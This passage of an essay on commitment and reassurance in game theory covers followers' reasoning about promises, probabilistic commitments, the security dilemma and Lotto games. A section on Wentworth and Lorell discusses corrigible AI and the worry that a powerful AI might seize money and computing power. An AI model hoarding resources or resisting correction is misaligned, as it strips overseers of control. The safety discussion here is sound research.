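Heitzig and Potham's robot has no bargaining position to protect, because its reward is the human's power. The main remaining drawback of a promise is lost flexibility. For example, a promise never to lock the office door would be harmful on a day when an intruder arrived. Suppose an intruder arrives one day in 1,000, and locking the door would then raise someone's chance of finishing their work from 0 to 0.9. The promise lowers people's chances by an average of 0.0009 a day, so it is worth making if it improves them by even 0.01 on ordinary days. An exception for intruders would reduce the loss, provided that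 people trusted the robot to use it only for intruders.

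## How the other party reasons about the actions left open

A promise not to take an action affects a follower only if the follower thought the leader might take it. Followers can judge a leader's remaining actions in at least three ways. A cautious follower assumes that the leader will take whichever action is worst for the follower's goal. An averaging follower treats all actions as equally likely. A predicting follower works out from the leader's interests which action the leader will choose. The human in the 2025 model by Heitzig and Potham is cautious, while followers in strategic models predict the leader's choice.

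### One lift and three kinds of traveller

In this invented example, a traveller has to catch a train. The bus gives them a 40% chance. A friend has also offered a lift, and she can do one of three things:

- drive straight to the station, so that the traveller is certain to catch the train
- deliver a parcel on the way, which gives the traveller a 50% chance
- finish her lunch first, so that the traveller is certain to miss it.

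The friend would most like to deliver the parcel, and would rather finish her lunch than drive straight there. The table gives the traveller's estimated chance of catching the train if they accept the lift.

| What the friend rules out | Cautious traveller | Averaging traveller | Predicting traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Driving straight there | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Finishing lunch | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
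| Delivering the parcel | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A traveller accepts the lift if their estimate is above 0.4, so each promise changes the choice of exactly one kind of traveller.

If the friend rules out driving straight there, the averaging traveller switches to the bus. Their real chance falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the friend was never going to drive straight there. The cautious estimate stays at 0, because removing actions can never lower a minimum. A friend who knew nothing about the train could therefore make this promise without lowering a cautious traveller's estimate, but could not be sure of that with an averaging traveller.

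If she rules out finishing lunch, the cautious traveller switches from the bus to the lift, and their real chance rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The predicting traveller learns nothing, because they already expected her to deliver the parcel.

If she rules out delivering the parcel, she will finish her lunch instead. The predicting traveller foresees this and takes the bus. The averaging traveller still gives the lift a probability of 0.5, accepts it and misses the train.

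The leader should therefore give up different actions under the two views. If the follower predicts what the leader will do, the leader usually has to give up the action she would most like to take, because that is the one the follower expects and responds to. In Ishii's first game, for example, player 1 gains by ruling out the row that always gives her a higher payoff. A cautious follower is reassured when the leader gives up the action the follower fears, which may be one the leader would never have taken. Ruling out such an action loses the leader little, but it doesn't change the reply of a follower who already predicts correctly.

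### When a promise lowers an average

Suppose an averaging follower's estimate is m, and the leader rules out an action that is worth v to the follower and that the follower had given probability w. If the follower now shares this probability among the remaining actions in proportion to their own probabilities, the estimate becomes

m + w(m − v)/(1 − w)

The estimate falls whenever v is greater than m. A leader who doesn't know the follower's goal can be sure not to lower the estimate only by giving up an action that is average or worse for every goal the follower might have.

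The robot's promise not to lock the office door fails this test. After hearing the promise, someone who had given equal weight to standing still, tidying and locking the door would raise their estimate of catching a train from 0.57 to 0.85, but lower their estimate of finishing a report from 0.67 to 0.55 and of getting a nap from 0.77 to 0.70.

The formula also shows why a predicting follower can ignore some promises. If the follower is sure that the leader won't take an action, w is 0 and the estimate doesn't change. If the follower is sure that the leader will take it, w is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so the follower has to make a new prediction. The 2026 result by Heitzig and Potham avoids this problem by assuming that the human gives some probability to every action the robot hasn't ruled out. The human in that paper can adapt to the robot's past behaviour, which can make some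 promises unnecessary, but doesn't respond to the robot's unseen plan.

One advantage of averaging over caution is that it gives the leader credit for partial promises. Suppose a robot has five possible actions, and only one achieves the human's goal. As the robot rules out the four bad actions one by one, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and finally 1. The cautious estimate stays at 0 until the last bad action is ruled out. A robot that assumes people are cautious would therefore see no benefit in the first three promises by themselves.

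But an average also depends on how the follower counts actions. If the traveller divides "finish lunch" into "finish lunch quickly" and "finish lunch slowly", the average for the lift falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and they take the bus. Dividing an action doesn't affect a minimum, but a far-fetched possibility can lower it. The friend could crash the car on purpose, so a strictly cautious traveller would never accept a lift from anyone who could do this.

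### Why the unlabelled buttons give the same result

Heitzig and Potham note that replacing the minimum with an average makes no difference in the game with two unlabelled buttons, because the robot can do either task after either button. Any rule that depends only on the set of remaining actions therefore gives both buttons the same value.

The rules also give the same result once the robot has labelled the buttons, because each button then leaves the robot with one action, and the minimum and the average of a single number are the same.

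Trying to predict the robot's choice doesn't help either. Even someone who knows the robot wants to be useful can't tell which labelling it has in mind, because the two are equally good.

The agreement depends on this symmetry. Suppose the robot could do A or B after button 1, but A, B or nothing after button 2. A cautious person would still value both buttons at 0, while someone who averages over the robot's possible actions would value them at 1/2 and 1/3. With a rationality parameter β of 5, the averaging person would press button 1 about 70% of the time.

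### Promises that might fail

So far, the follower has known which actions remain and what each would lead to, but a leader whose actions have uncertain results can often promise only a probability. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) describes a robot that can open a gate for a person with a switch that works 70% of the time. If the robot has time for two attempts, it can promise that the gate will open with a probability of at least 0.91.

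Durfee and Singh say that an agent keeps such a promise if it follows a plan that meets the promised probability on average, whatever the result on a given occasion. The robot keeps its promise by trying the switch twice, even if the gate stays shut.

By this definition, a probabilistic commitment is also a commitment to a restricted set. The robot rules out every plan that falls short of the promised probability and can choose freely among the rest. A higher probability or an earlier deadline leaves the robot fewer plans and is worth at least as much to the follower.

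The leader often has to trade one for the other. In another of Durfee and Singh's examples, an agent can promise a human operator an analysis within two minutes with probability 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. If she gets the slower promise, the operator can prepare to use the analysis. With the faster one, she starts doing the analysis herself as a backup and is worse off overall.

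*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) considers a leader that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. The leader has to do the worst-case reasoning, because it must meet the promised probability in every one of them. The follower can therefore rely on the promise without knowing the environment either.

The agent considers only plans that keep the promise and chooses one with the smallest maximum regret. A plan's regret in an environment is the difference between what the plan earns there and the most the agent could have earned, while still keeping the promise, if it had known the environment from the start.

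In the paper's main example, an agent starts in one of two places, A, and promises to be there at the end. One action in A always pays 2. Another always pays the same amount, either 1, 3 or 5, but the agent has to try it to find out which. If there are only two steps, the agent has no time to earn anything in the other place. Taking the safe action twice earns 4, which could be 6 less than the best possible result. Trying the unknown action first and then taking whichever action pays more earns at most 1 less than the best possible result. The agent can reduce its maximum expected shortfall, or regret, to about 0.86 by choosing the second plan with probability 6/7 and the first with probability 1/7.

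An agent can also keep its promise and still end up where it can no longer achieve the promised probability. In another example, an agent promises to reach a place with probability 0.8 in two steps. After an unlucky first step, no plan gives it a 0.8 chance. It hasn't broken the promise, because the 0.8 was an average over everywhere the first step might have taken it. But it has to recalculate the probability it is still committed to, and a follower who sees where it has landed should do the same.

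### Opening a gate and keeping it open

A promise about one deadline leaves the follower, called the recipient in this literature, unsure what will happen before then. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) show in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* that this uncertainty matters more for promises to maintain a condition than for promises to bring one about.

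In their example, the recipient starts at position 5 on a line from 0 to 14. It has 15 steps and earns 1 for each step it spends at either end. A gate between positions 0 and 1, when shut, blocks the way to the left end. If the gate is always open, the recipient walks left and earns 10. If the gate is always shut, it walks right and earns 6.

Suppose the gate is shut and the leader promises to open it by step 9. The recipient pessimistically assumes the gate will stay shut until then, so it walks right. The gate opens at step 4, when the recipient has reached position 9 and is closer to the right end. The recipient carries on and earns 6, which is 4 less than it could have earned if it had known when the gate would open.

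Zhang and colleagues prove that this pessimistic assumption makes the recipient worse off by at most the difference between an always-open gate and an always-shut one, which is 4 here. The only possible surprise is that the gate opens early, which can't make the recipient's plan any worse. The proof assumes that the gate changes at most once, that the recipient never prefers it shut, and that the leader does no better than promised.

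Now suppose the gate starts open, and the leader promises some probability that it will stay open until step 7. In the extreme case, that probability is 0, so the leader guarantees nothing. The recipient therefore assumes the worst, that the gate will shut immediately, and takes a step to the right. When it sees that the gate is still open, it concludes that the gate will stay open until step 7, and turns back. The gate shuts at step 6, just as the recipient reaches it. The right end is now 13 steps away and only nine steps remain, so the recipient earns nothing. Its loss is 10, which exceeds the limit of 4.

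A recipient that ignored the gate and always walked right would earn 6 in both cases, so it would never lose more than 4. Relying on a promise to keep the gate open can be worse than ignoring that promise, but this is never true of a promise to open the gate.

The recipient's mistake was to be pessimistic only about the first step. The human in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model would plan for the worst at every step, so they would keep walking right and earn 6.

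In a longer study, *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023) compare five assumptions a recipient could make about the timing. They test the assumptions on 2,500 randomly generated leader-recipient pairs in each of four settings, with three ways of choosing the promise. The table gives the lowest and highest average losses across these 12 combinations, as percentages of the difference between an always-open gate and an always-shut one.

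| Recipient's assumption | Promise to open the gate | Promise to keep it open |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is open for as little time as the promise allows | 0.01–0.4% | 0.01–23% |
| The gate is open for as long as the promise allows | 2.7–38% | 4.8–50% |
| The gate changes when this would make the recipient's best plan worth least | 0.01–0.4% | 0.5–15% |
| The gate changes at the time that minimises the recipient's maximum regret | 0.7–10% | 4.5–23% |
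| The gate is equally likely to change at each step | 0.01–53% | 0.01–9.5% |

The best way to reason about a promise depends partly on the kind of promise. Pessimism works very well for promises to open the gate, but no assumption is reliably good for promises to keep it open. Spreading the risk evenly over time, a kind of averaging, has the least severe worst case for promises to keep the gate open but the most severe for promises to open it.

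The leader can solve much of the problem by promising more. In a simulation in the 2020 paper, the leader stated probabilities for three times instead of one. This greatly reduced the recipient's losses from promises to keep the gate open, but it left the leader less free to change plans. A promise that is certain to hold until the deadline avoids the problem completely, because the recipient knows the gate will be open at every step until then. A binding promise not to lock the office door is an example, even though it is a promise to keep something as it is.

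### What the leader has to know

A leader who wants to steer a predicting follower needs to know enough about the follower's payoffs to work out the reply. This knowledge can be probabilistic. Suppose driver 1 in Chicken thinks there is a probability q that driver 2 would rather die than swerve. If she throws away her wheel, her expected payoff is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5), or 1 − 6q. Swerving guarantees her at least −1, so throwing away the wheel is a bad idea if q is above one third.

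A leader who is unsure of the follower's payoffs can also offer a choice of commitments. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) studies a leader who assigns a probability to each of the follower's possible payoffs. The leader offers a short menu of promises and says how much each would be worth to the leader. The follower then picks the promise with the highest total value for both.

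The leader can narrow down the menu without knowing anything about the follower's payoffs. For any given deadline, as the promised probability rises, the leader's value falls and the follower's value rises, each along a line made of straight segments that get steeper. The total of the two values along any one of the leader's segments is therefore highest at one of that segment's ends. The leader needs to consider only the points where its own line bends and the line's two ends.

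As an invented example, suppose that the leader's value is 10 for any promised probability up to 0.6, and then falls steadily to 6 for a probability of 1. The only promises worth considering are 0.6 and 1. A promised probability p is worth 12p to one possible follower and 6p to another, and the leader thinks they are equally likely. The total values are:

| Promised probability | Total with first follower | Total with second follower | Average |
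|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| Follower chooses from both | 18 | 13.6 | 15.8 |

Like the labelled buttons, the menu lets the follower use knowledge that the leader doesn't have. But this works only if the follower cares about the total. A selfish follower of either type would choose 1, and the average would fall to 15.

A leader doesn't need to know a cautious follower's payoffs to reassure them, but does need other information. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 robot needs a list of possible goals, an estimate of how reliably people choose better actions, and a model of their habits and of what they expect from each other. It also has to assume that people are cautious. If they average instead, a promise the robot considers harmless could put them off a good plan, as it did the averaging traveller.

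Even an accurate estimate of reliability may not be enough to predict what people will do. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a human repeatedly chooses between an action that gives a reward of 1 and lets them continue, and one that gives no reward and ends the opportunity for good. If β is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99, the equations have three solutions, in which the human chooses the better action 63%, 93% or almost 100% of the time. People who expect to make mistakes later think that continuing is worth less, so they take less care now. There can be several solutions only when a situation can repeat itself.

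Heitzig and Potham also warn that a robot might learn a convenient but inaccurate model of people, which would amount to wishful thinking.

Some promises are fairly safe even if the leader knows neither the follower's goal nor how the follower reasons. If an action is the worst one for every goal on the list, ruling it out can't lower the follower's minimum or average for any of them. If the leader would never have taken it, and the follower knows this, ruling it out doesn't change the follower's prediction either. The remaining risk, described earlier, is that making a bad option look better can lead people to choose it more often by mistake.

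### Testing how people reason

Heitzig and Potham's models and the simulated followers in the gate studies by Zhang and colleagues do not show which kind of reasoning people use. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people.

Researchers could turn the lift example into an experiment by telling each participant what the friend prefers and which action she has ruled out, then asking whether they would take the lift or the bus. If people who would otherwise accept the lift refuse it after she rules out driving straight there, they are probably averaging. If they refuse it only after she rules out delivering the parcel, they are probably predicting her choice. If people who would otherwise take the bus accept the lift once she rules out finishing lunch, they are probably being cautious.

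## When the other party's safety benefits the one who commits

A promise can make the follower safer without helping the leader. Heitzig and Potham's robot still gains, because its reward is the human's power. A firm or state that cares only about its own results gains only if the follower, feeling safer, does something that helps it, and in some games the follower has no such action.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

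In a two-player zero-sum game, such as a penalty kick, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The table gives invented chances of a goal.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | 30% | 90% |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 90% | 60% |

If the kicker chooses her side at random, shooting left with probability one third, she scores 70% of the time wherever the keeper dives. This is her guaranteed payoff, the most she can be sure of. If she publicly rules out shooting left, he dives right and she scores 60% of the time. If she rules out shooting right, he dives left and she scores 30% of the time.

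Restricting her own actions cannot raise her guaranteed payoff, for the same reason that a lone decision-maker never gains from losing an option. Every plan she has left was available before, and the keeper can respond to it in the same ways, so its worst result is unchanged.

This proof works in every game in which the other player's options stay the same. Zero-sum games are special because a player can't expect to get more than the guarantee. Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that this follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that every equilibrium of such a game gives a player exactly the guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, by contrast, throwing away the wheel lowers driver 1's guarantee but raises her payoff.

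The kicker's promise not to shoot right reassures the keeper, because it lowers the worst he faces when he dives left from a 90% chance of a goal to 30%. But she loses whatever he gains. A leader can benefit from reassuring a follower only if their interests partly match.

### The cost of guarding against a partner

In this invented example, two firms could run a joint research project worth 6 to each. Working together would give the leader five ways to harm the follower, such as copying its designs or hiring away its staff. The follower would have to spend 2 to guard against each one. The last column assumes that the leader loses 1 for each move it gives up.

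| Moves ruled out | Follower's guarding cost | Follower's gain from joining | Does it join? | Leader's overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −4 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | No | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | Perhaps | −2 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Yes | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | Yes | 1 |

With no promises, the follower would have to give up 10 to gain 6, so it declines. Once the leader has ruled out three moves, the follower gives up only 4 and accepts. The follower would prefer that the leader rule out all five, but the leader has no reason to go further. The promises are worth making as long as the leader gives up less than 2 for each one.

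This works even if the follower doesn't assume the worst. Suppose it would lose 20 if the leader used a move it hadn't guarded against. The follower would then guard against any move it thought more than 10% likely and accept the risk of the others. Without promises, it would join only if it thought each of the five moves was less than 6% likely, because at 6% its average loss would be 6. With three moves ruled out, it would join however little it trusted the leader.

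The leader needs a rough idea of how much the follower wants the project, but doesn't need to know why. If the project were equally likely to be worth 3, 6 or 9 to the follower, the leader would do best to rule out four moves. The follower would then join in every case, and the leader would gain 2. If the leader ruled out only three moves, the follower would decline one time in three, and the leader's average gain would be 1.

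### The security dilemma

Neighbouring states can't walk away from each other as the two firms can. Jervis (1978) describes the resulting problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain thought it could only be meant for use against Britain.

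A state therefore has a selfish reason to reassure its neighbours. If they feel safer, they may buy fewer weapons that they could also use to attack it. Suppose the follower in the last example had to guard against all five moves whether or not it joined the project, and the leader lost 1 countering each guard. Ruling out three moves would leave the follower 6 better off and the leader 3 better off, even without a project.

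Reassurance can also prevent an attack that comes from fear. Suppose a state would lose 10 if its neighbour struck first, 4 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. It does best to strike if it thinks the chance of the neighbour attacking is above 40%. The neighbour can protect itself by giving up the ability to make a surprise attack, which removes the state's reason to strike. Jervis describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev attempted this kind of reassurance during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also stressed to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it couldn't successfully attack the United States. Kennedy therefore had no reason to strike first. However, Khrushchev's statement only described the military balance and didn't give up any option.

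The same logic applies to a panic. Jervis discusses a proposal to guarantee white residents of Rhodesia a fair price for their property if they left the country. Suppose everyone was willing to stay as long as most others did, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave, when property would sell for less. With the guarantee, people would lose less by leaving late, so they would have less reason to rush. Such a guarantee can cost little, because few people claim the money if it works.

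### Which weapons to give up

A state that gives up weapons may need them to defend itself, so ideally it would give up only the ability to attack. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the back, so that they could defend themselves but not start a fight.

Most weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they protected its advancing troops. Even a line of forts can help an aggressor by protecting one border while its army crosses another. Jervis still thinks some distinctions are possible. Forts and fixed guns can't occupy foreign territory, and most countries at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were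 especially useful for attacking.

Reassurance has other risks. A state that makes its rival less vulnerable loses some power to coerce it, and the rival may use its safety to cause trouble elsewhere. A state that shows how much it values cooperation may find that the other side demands more to keep cooperating. Jervis gives the example of the French president Charles de Gaulle, who successfully threatened to break up the European Common Market unless his partners gave way. Some rivals also aren't afraid at all, as in the 1930s, when Britain treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances and its attempts to satisfy him helped bring disaster to Europe.

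### When the other side's motives are unknown

In a simple model of the security dilemma, two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each state knows whether it is benign or hostile itself but doesn't know about the other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs to illustrate it:

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
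|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state does better by defecting whatever the other does. A benign state prefers to cooperate only if the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If both states are benign but each thinks the other is only 40% likely to be benign, both defect and get a payoff of 0.

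A visible commitment can help here. If a benign state publicly gives up the option of defecting, a benign rival will cooperate, because it gets 2 instead of 1. A hostile rival will defect. Let t be the chance that the rival is benign. The committing state then expects 2t − (1 − t) = 3t − 1, which is better than 0 when t is above one third. If t is 40%, for example, it expects 0.2.

Jervis writes that states would gladly give up the power to defect if others did the same, but should keep it if others don't. In this model, the advice to keep it is right when trust is below one third, but too cautious when trust is between one third and one half, as long as the rival sees the commitment before it acts.

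### Starting with small stakes

A state can also try to show that it is benign while keeping most of its power to do harm. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd develops a theory in which trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

In the version that Yoder and Haynes test, the two states play twice. The second round has the payoffs in the table, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by a number α. Reassurance works best if benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states don't, because the first round then reveals which states are benign.

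- A hostile state that cooperates in the first round loses α, whatever the other does. In return, it can exploit a benign rival in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. It therefore defects straight away if α is above 2t.
- A benign state that cooperates in the first round gains α if the other is benign and loses α if the other is hostile. It also gains 2t on average from cooperation in the second round. If t is below one half, it takes the risk as long as α is below 2t/(1 − 2t).

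The second limit is always higher than the first, so some level of first-round stakes works however low trust is. But the range becomes very narrow:

| Chance that the other is benign | Lowest α that works | Highest α that works |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

A state that slightly misjudges its rival's trust could easily choose stakes that are too high or too low.

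Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all students, who played for small sums. As predicted, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. With the lowest stakes, less than 60% of the people who cooperated in the first round were benign, because many hostile players were cooperating to gain trust. With the highest stakes, nearly 85% of those who cooperated were benign, but fewer benign players risked cooperating.

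The effect was much weaker than the theory predicts. When players had only a one-third chance of facing a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even with intermediate stakes. This gives some support to offensive realists, who think states can't learn each other's intentions and must assume the worst.

A follower who always assumes the worst disregards signs of good intentions and considers only what the other party can still do. If a state destroys all its long-range missiles, its neighbour is safe from them whatever the state's motives. If it destroys only a tenth of them as a gesture of goodwill, a neighbour this cautious is hardly any safer. The experiment tested only gestures of goodwill, because a player who cooperated in the first round could still defect in the second. Binding restrictions might have worked better.

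The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an example of both. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side therefore had fewer weapons to guard against, whatever it thought of the other. Soviet acceptance of the treaty was also a signal, since a government that planned to attack Western Europe would have had more reason to keep its missiles. Kydd applies his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

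*Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* argues that Gorbachev's understanding of the security dilemma and the influence of his advisers changed how much he trusted the United States. On this account, agreeing to inspections was an act of trust because it made the Soviet Union more vulnerable. Between 1985 and 1987, Gorbachev also released dissidents and relaxed limits on emigration. These steps increased Western trust too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from giving up weapons.

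### Cooks who share a kitchen

Agents with a common purpose have a simpler reason to make each other's work easier. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) develop this idea as a way to make AI systems safer. They distinguish terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they help with something else.

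Someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while fetching the cocoa powder, they will take care not to melt the oven or smash the eggs, because they still need them. An instrumental goal therefore comes with an unstated condition not to make the rest of the plan much harder.

The condition is broader in a restaurant. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's success doesn't know what the next customers will order, so he avoids wasting any ingredient or damaging any tool that a later dish might need. If he uses some eggs, he also puts the rest back where his colleagues will look for them, or tells his colleagues where the eggs are. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents pursuing instrumental goals do well to be predictable, to share information about what they are doing and to stay out of each other's way.

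This bears on the common worry that a powerful AI might seize money and computing power whatever it wanted, since both are useful for almost any goal. In the restaurant, the chef needs clean plates and counter space for nearly every dish, but he has no reason to hoard them because he wants his colleagues to have them too.

Wentworth and Lorell then suggest building an AI system with no terminal goal, which would avoid interfering with what most agents need. They hope that it would be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it or shut it down. Like the assurance view, their proposal doesn't require the system to know what each person wants.

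A commenter on the essay raised the main objection, that the chefs already share an end. Suppose putting the eggs back takes a chef ten seconds and saves the next chef two minutes. If he cares about the restaurant, he puts them back, even if he gives his colleague's time only a tenth of the weight of his own. But if he cares only about his own dishes, he loses ten seconds and gains nothing, unless the other chefs return the favour. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city.

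A reply in the same discussion is that very different goals may lead to similar conditions about not interfering with others. A system that followed those conditions would build computers and robots only in ways that left other agents' plans intact. This may describe a safe system well, but it doesn't explain why a system with different goals would follow the conditions. Its designers would have to build them in.

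People who share a goal can still interfere with each other. Another commenter points out that a head chef might close the restaurant for renovation, which could be good for the business in the long run but would keep the other chefs from cooking in the meantime.

### Announcing where one's forces will go

Commitment can help the player who makes it even in contests that look like pure conflict. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide limited forces among several prizes, and whoever sends more to a prize wins it. A player who always divides their forces the same way is easy to beat, so players usually randomise. The General Lotto game is a variant that is easier to analyse because each player's forces have to stay within budget only on average. If the prizes are worth 1 in total and the players have budgets X and Y, with X smaller than Y, the weaker player expects to win X/(2Y) and the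 stronger player expects to win the rest.

In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) let one player publicly commit forces to a prize before the contest. The opponent can match those forces and win the prize, or withdraw and lose it. The two players then compete for the other prizes with their remaining forces.

Suppose the leader has a budget of 2, the opponent has 1, and one prize is worth 0.6. Without a commitment, the leader expects 0.75. If the leader commits slightly more than 1 to that prize, the opponent can't match it. Each then has about 1 left to compete for the remaining 0.4, so the leader expects 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

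The leader can gain here, even though whatever it wins the opponent loses, because the opponent has fewer options after the announcement. The proof about zero-sum games assumes that those options stay the same. In the ordinary game, the opponent can send more than 1 to a prize some of the time, as long as its average stays within budget. The rules forbid this after the announcement. If they allowed it, the opponent would send just enough to win the big prize almost every time, leaving the leader with only about 0.4. Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020) make the same point about an earlier version of the model in *When showing your hand pays off*.

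Even under these rules, a weaker player never gains from an announcement if both players value the prizes equally. But if they value the prizes differently, they are no longer in pure conflict. Suppose the leader has a budget of 0.8 and values two prizes at 0.9 and 0.1, while the opponent has a budget of 1 and values them at 0.1 and 0.9. The formulas of Paarporn and colleagues give the ordinary game three equilibria, worth about 0.92, 0.87 and 0.40 to the leader. If the leader commits 0.32 to its favourite prize, the opponent does better to withdraw from that prize and save its forces for the other. The announcement thus secures the leader an expected payoff of about 0.92, roughly the best of the three results.

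A third player can also make an announcement worthwhile. Chandan and colleagues study two players who each fight a common adversary over separate prizes. In their version, winning a prize adds its value to a player's payoff and losing it subtracts the same amount. In an example using their formulas, the adversary has a budget of 1, player 1 has 0.95 and player 2 has 0.8. Player 1's prizes are worth 1.5 in total, including one worth 0.5, and player 2's are worth 1.

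| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | −0.08 | 1.00 | −0.93 |
| Player 1 commits just under 0.15 to the prize worth 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.44 |

Without an announcement, the adversary sends all its forces against player 1. After the announcement, it uses a force of 0.15 to take the prize worth 0.5. Player 1's other prizes are then slightly less attractive than player 2's, so the adversary sends most of its remaining forces against player 2. Player 1 and the adversary both gain, and all of their gains come from player 2's losses.

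Player 1 would benefit even from publicly conceding the prize without a fight, and would still get about 0.37. But Chandan and colleagues prove that player 1 can never gain by throwing away forces. That would make player 1's prizes easier for the adversary to win, whereas conceding a prize leaves the adversary less to fight for on that front.

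## What makes a restriction binding and visible

Most of the models described so far assume that the follower can see a restriction and knows it will hold. In practice, a follower may see the leader's move unclearly, or suspect that the leader can undo it.

### A slightly unreliable signal

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a leader can lose the whole advantage of moving first if there is even a slight chance that the follower misreads the move. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, use a game similar to Bagwell's example. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first, and S and C stand for Stackelberg and Cournot.

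| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader does better playing C whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If the follower can't see the leader's move, both play C and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader can visibly commit to S, the follower also plays S and the leader gets 4.80.

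Suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, a signal of C must be an error, so the follower ignores it and plays S. But then the leader can switch to C without changing the follower's reply, and get 6.40. The follower therefore can't be certain of S in equilibrium.

If the follower is certain that the leader chose C, both play C. This is stable because a leader who switched to S would get only 1.60. It is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, however small the chance of error.

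*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action also removes the benefit of committing. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to incur that cost, so the leader is free to do something else.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomise. Bagwell's example also has an equilibrium of this kind, in which the leader keeps most of the advantage.

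In Huck and Müller's game with a 10% chance of error, the leader in this equilibrium plays S 90% of the time. When the follower sees C, the leader is equally likely to have played C or S, since each case occurs 9% of the time. The follower is therefore indifferent between the two replies, and plays S after 37.5% of C signals. The leader's expected payoff is 4.60 from either action. With a 1% chance of error, it rises to 4.78, so the leader's advantage shrinks gradually as the signal gets less accurate.

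The equilibrium in which both always play C still exists, as does a third one close to it. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how players choose between equilibria to argue for the one that favours the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the analysis to games with more players. They find that in almost all of these games, at least one outcome predicted for perfect observation is still approximately an equilibrium outcome when observation is slightly noisy.

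### Testing the signal in a laboratory

Huck and Müller tested these predictions on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, put it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the other one on the outside. The follower replied before opening the envelope. Everyone kept the same role but faced a new opponent each round.

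| Chance of a wrong signal | Rounds | Leaders who played S in the first round | Leaders who played S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

A 10% chance of error discouraged leaders at first, but most of them learned to play S. In the last round, commitment was even more common with a 1% error rate than with perfect signals. Huck and Müller think the players with perfect signals got bored and tried something different.

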